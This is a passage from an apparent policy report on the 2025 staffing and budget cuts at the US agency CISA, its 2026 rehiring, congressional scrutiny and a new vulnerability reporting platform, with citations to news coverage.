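Stamos's alternative was to restaff CISA, the agency Congress had already assigned this kind of work. In April 2025, the administration was planning to cut about 1,300 people from CISA, including around half of its full-time staff and 40% of its contractors, according to *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025). By June 2025, the agency had lost fewer people than that, roughly 1,000 or nearly a third of its workforce, according to *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025).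 Some lost their jobs and others chose to leave. The White House also proposed cutting CISA's 2026 budget by $491 million, about a sixth.

The administration said it was returning CISA to its core mission of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. It also had a political grievance over CISA's work against false information about elections, which many conservatives believed had suppressed their views. Ending that work would explain only part of the cuts, because the plans also included large reductions at the agency's centre for analysing risks to critical infrastructure, whose work is much closer to the core mission.

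By 2026 the agency was hiring again. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that Andersen planned to recruit about 300 people. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that roughly 250 prospective employees were still waiting for clearance in September, and that Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. If all of them joined, they would replace about a quarter of the people who had left.

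Democrats argued that the cuts had weakened the agency just as attacks were increasing. In June, Senator Mark Warner asked whether CISA could still support states and cities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). In August, House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to investigate. A month later they introduced a bill that would require CISA to determine how many people it needs and what skills they should have (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*).

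The staff losses probably did the most harm to the agency's work helping thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies find and repair their exposed machines, which takes many people who know the local organisations. A small team can write a directive, and the smaller agency still issued its patching directive three weeks early. It also helped to open Gold Eagle less than two weeks late.

CISA's share of the work may also be growing. The CERT Coordination Center announced on its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* that CISA would launch its own reporting platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026 and handle its cases there directly. From 17 November, anyone who wanted CISA to act on a flaw would have to use it. CISA would then have more control over the reports but would also need enough analysts to deal with them.
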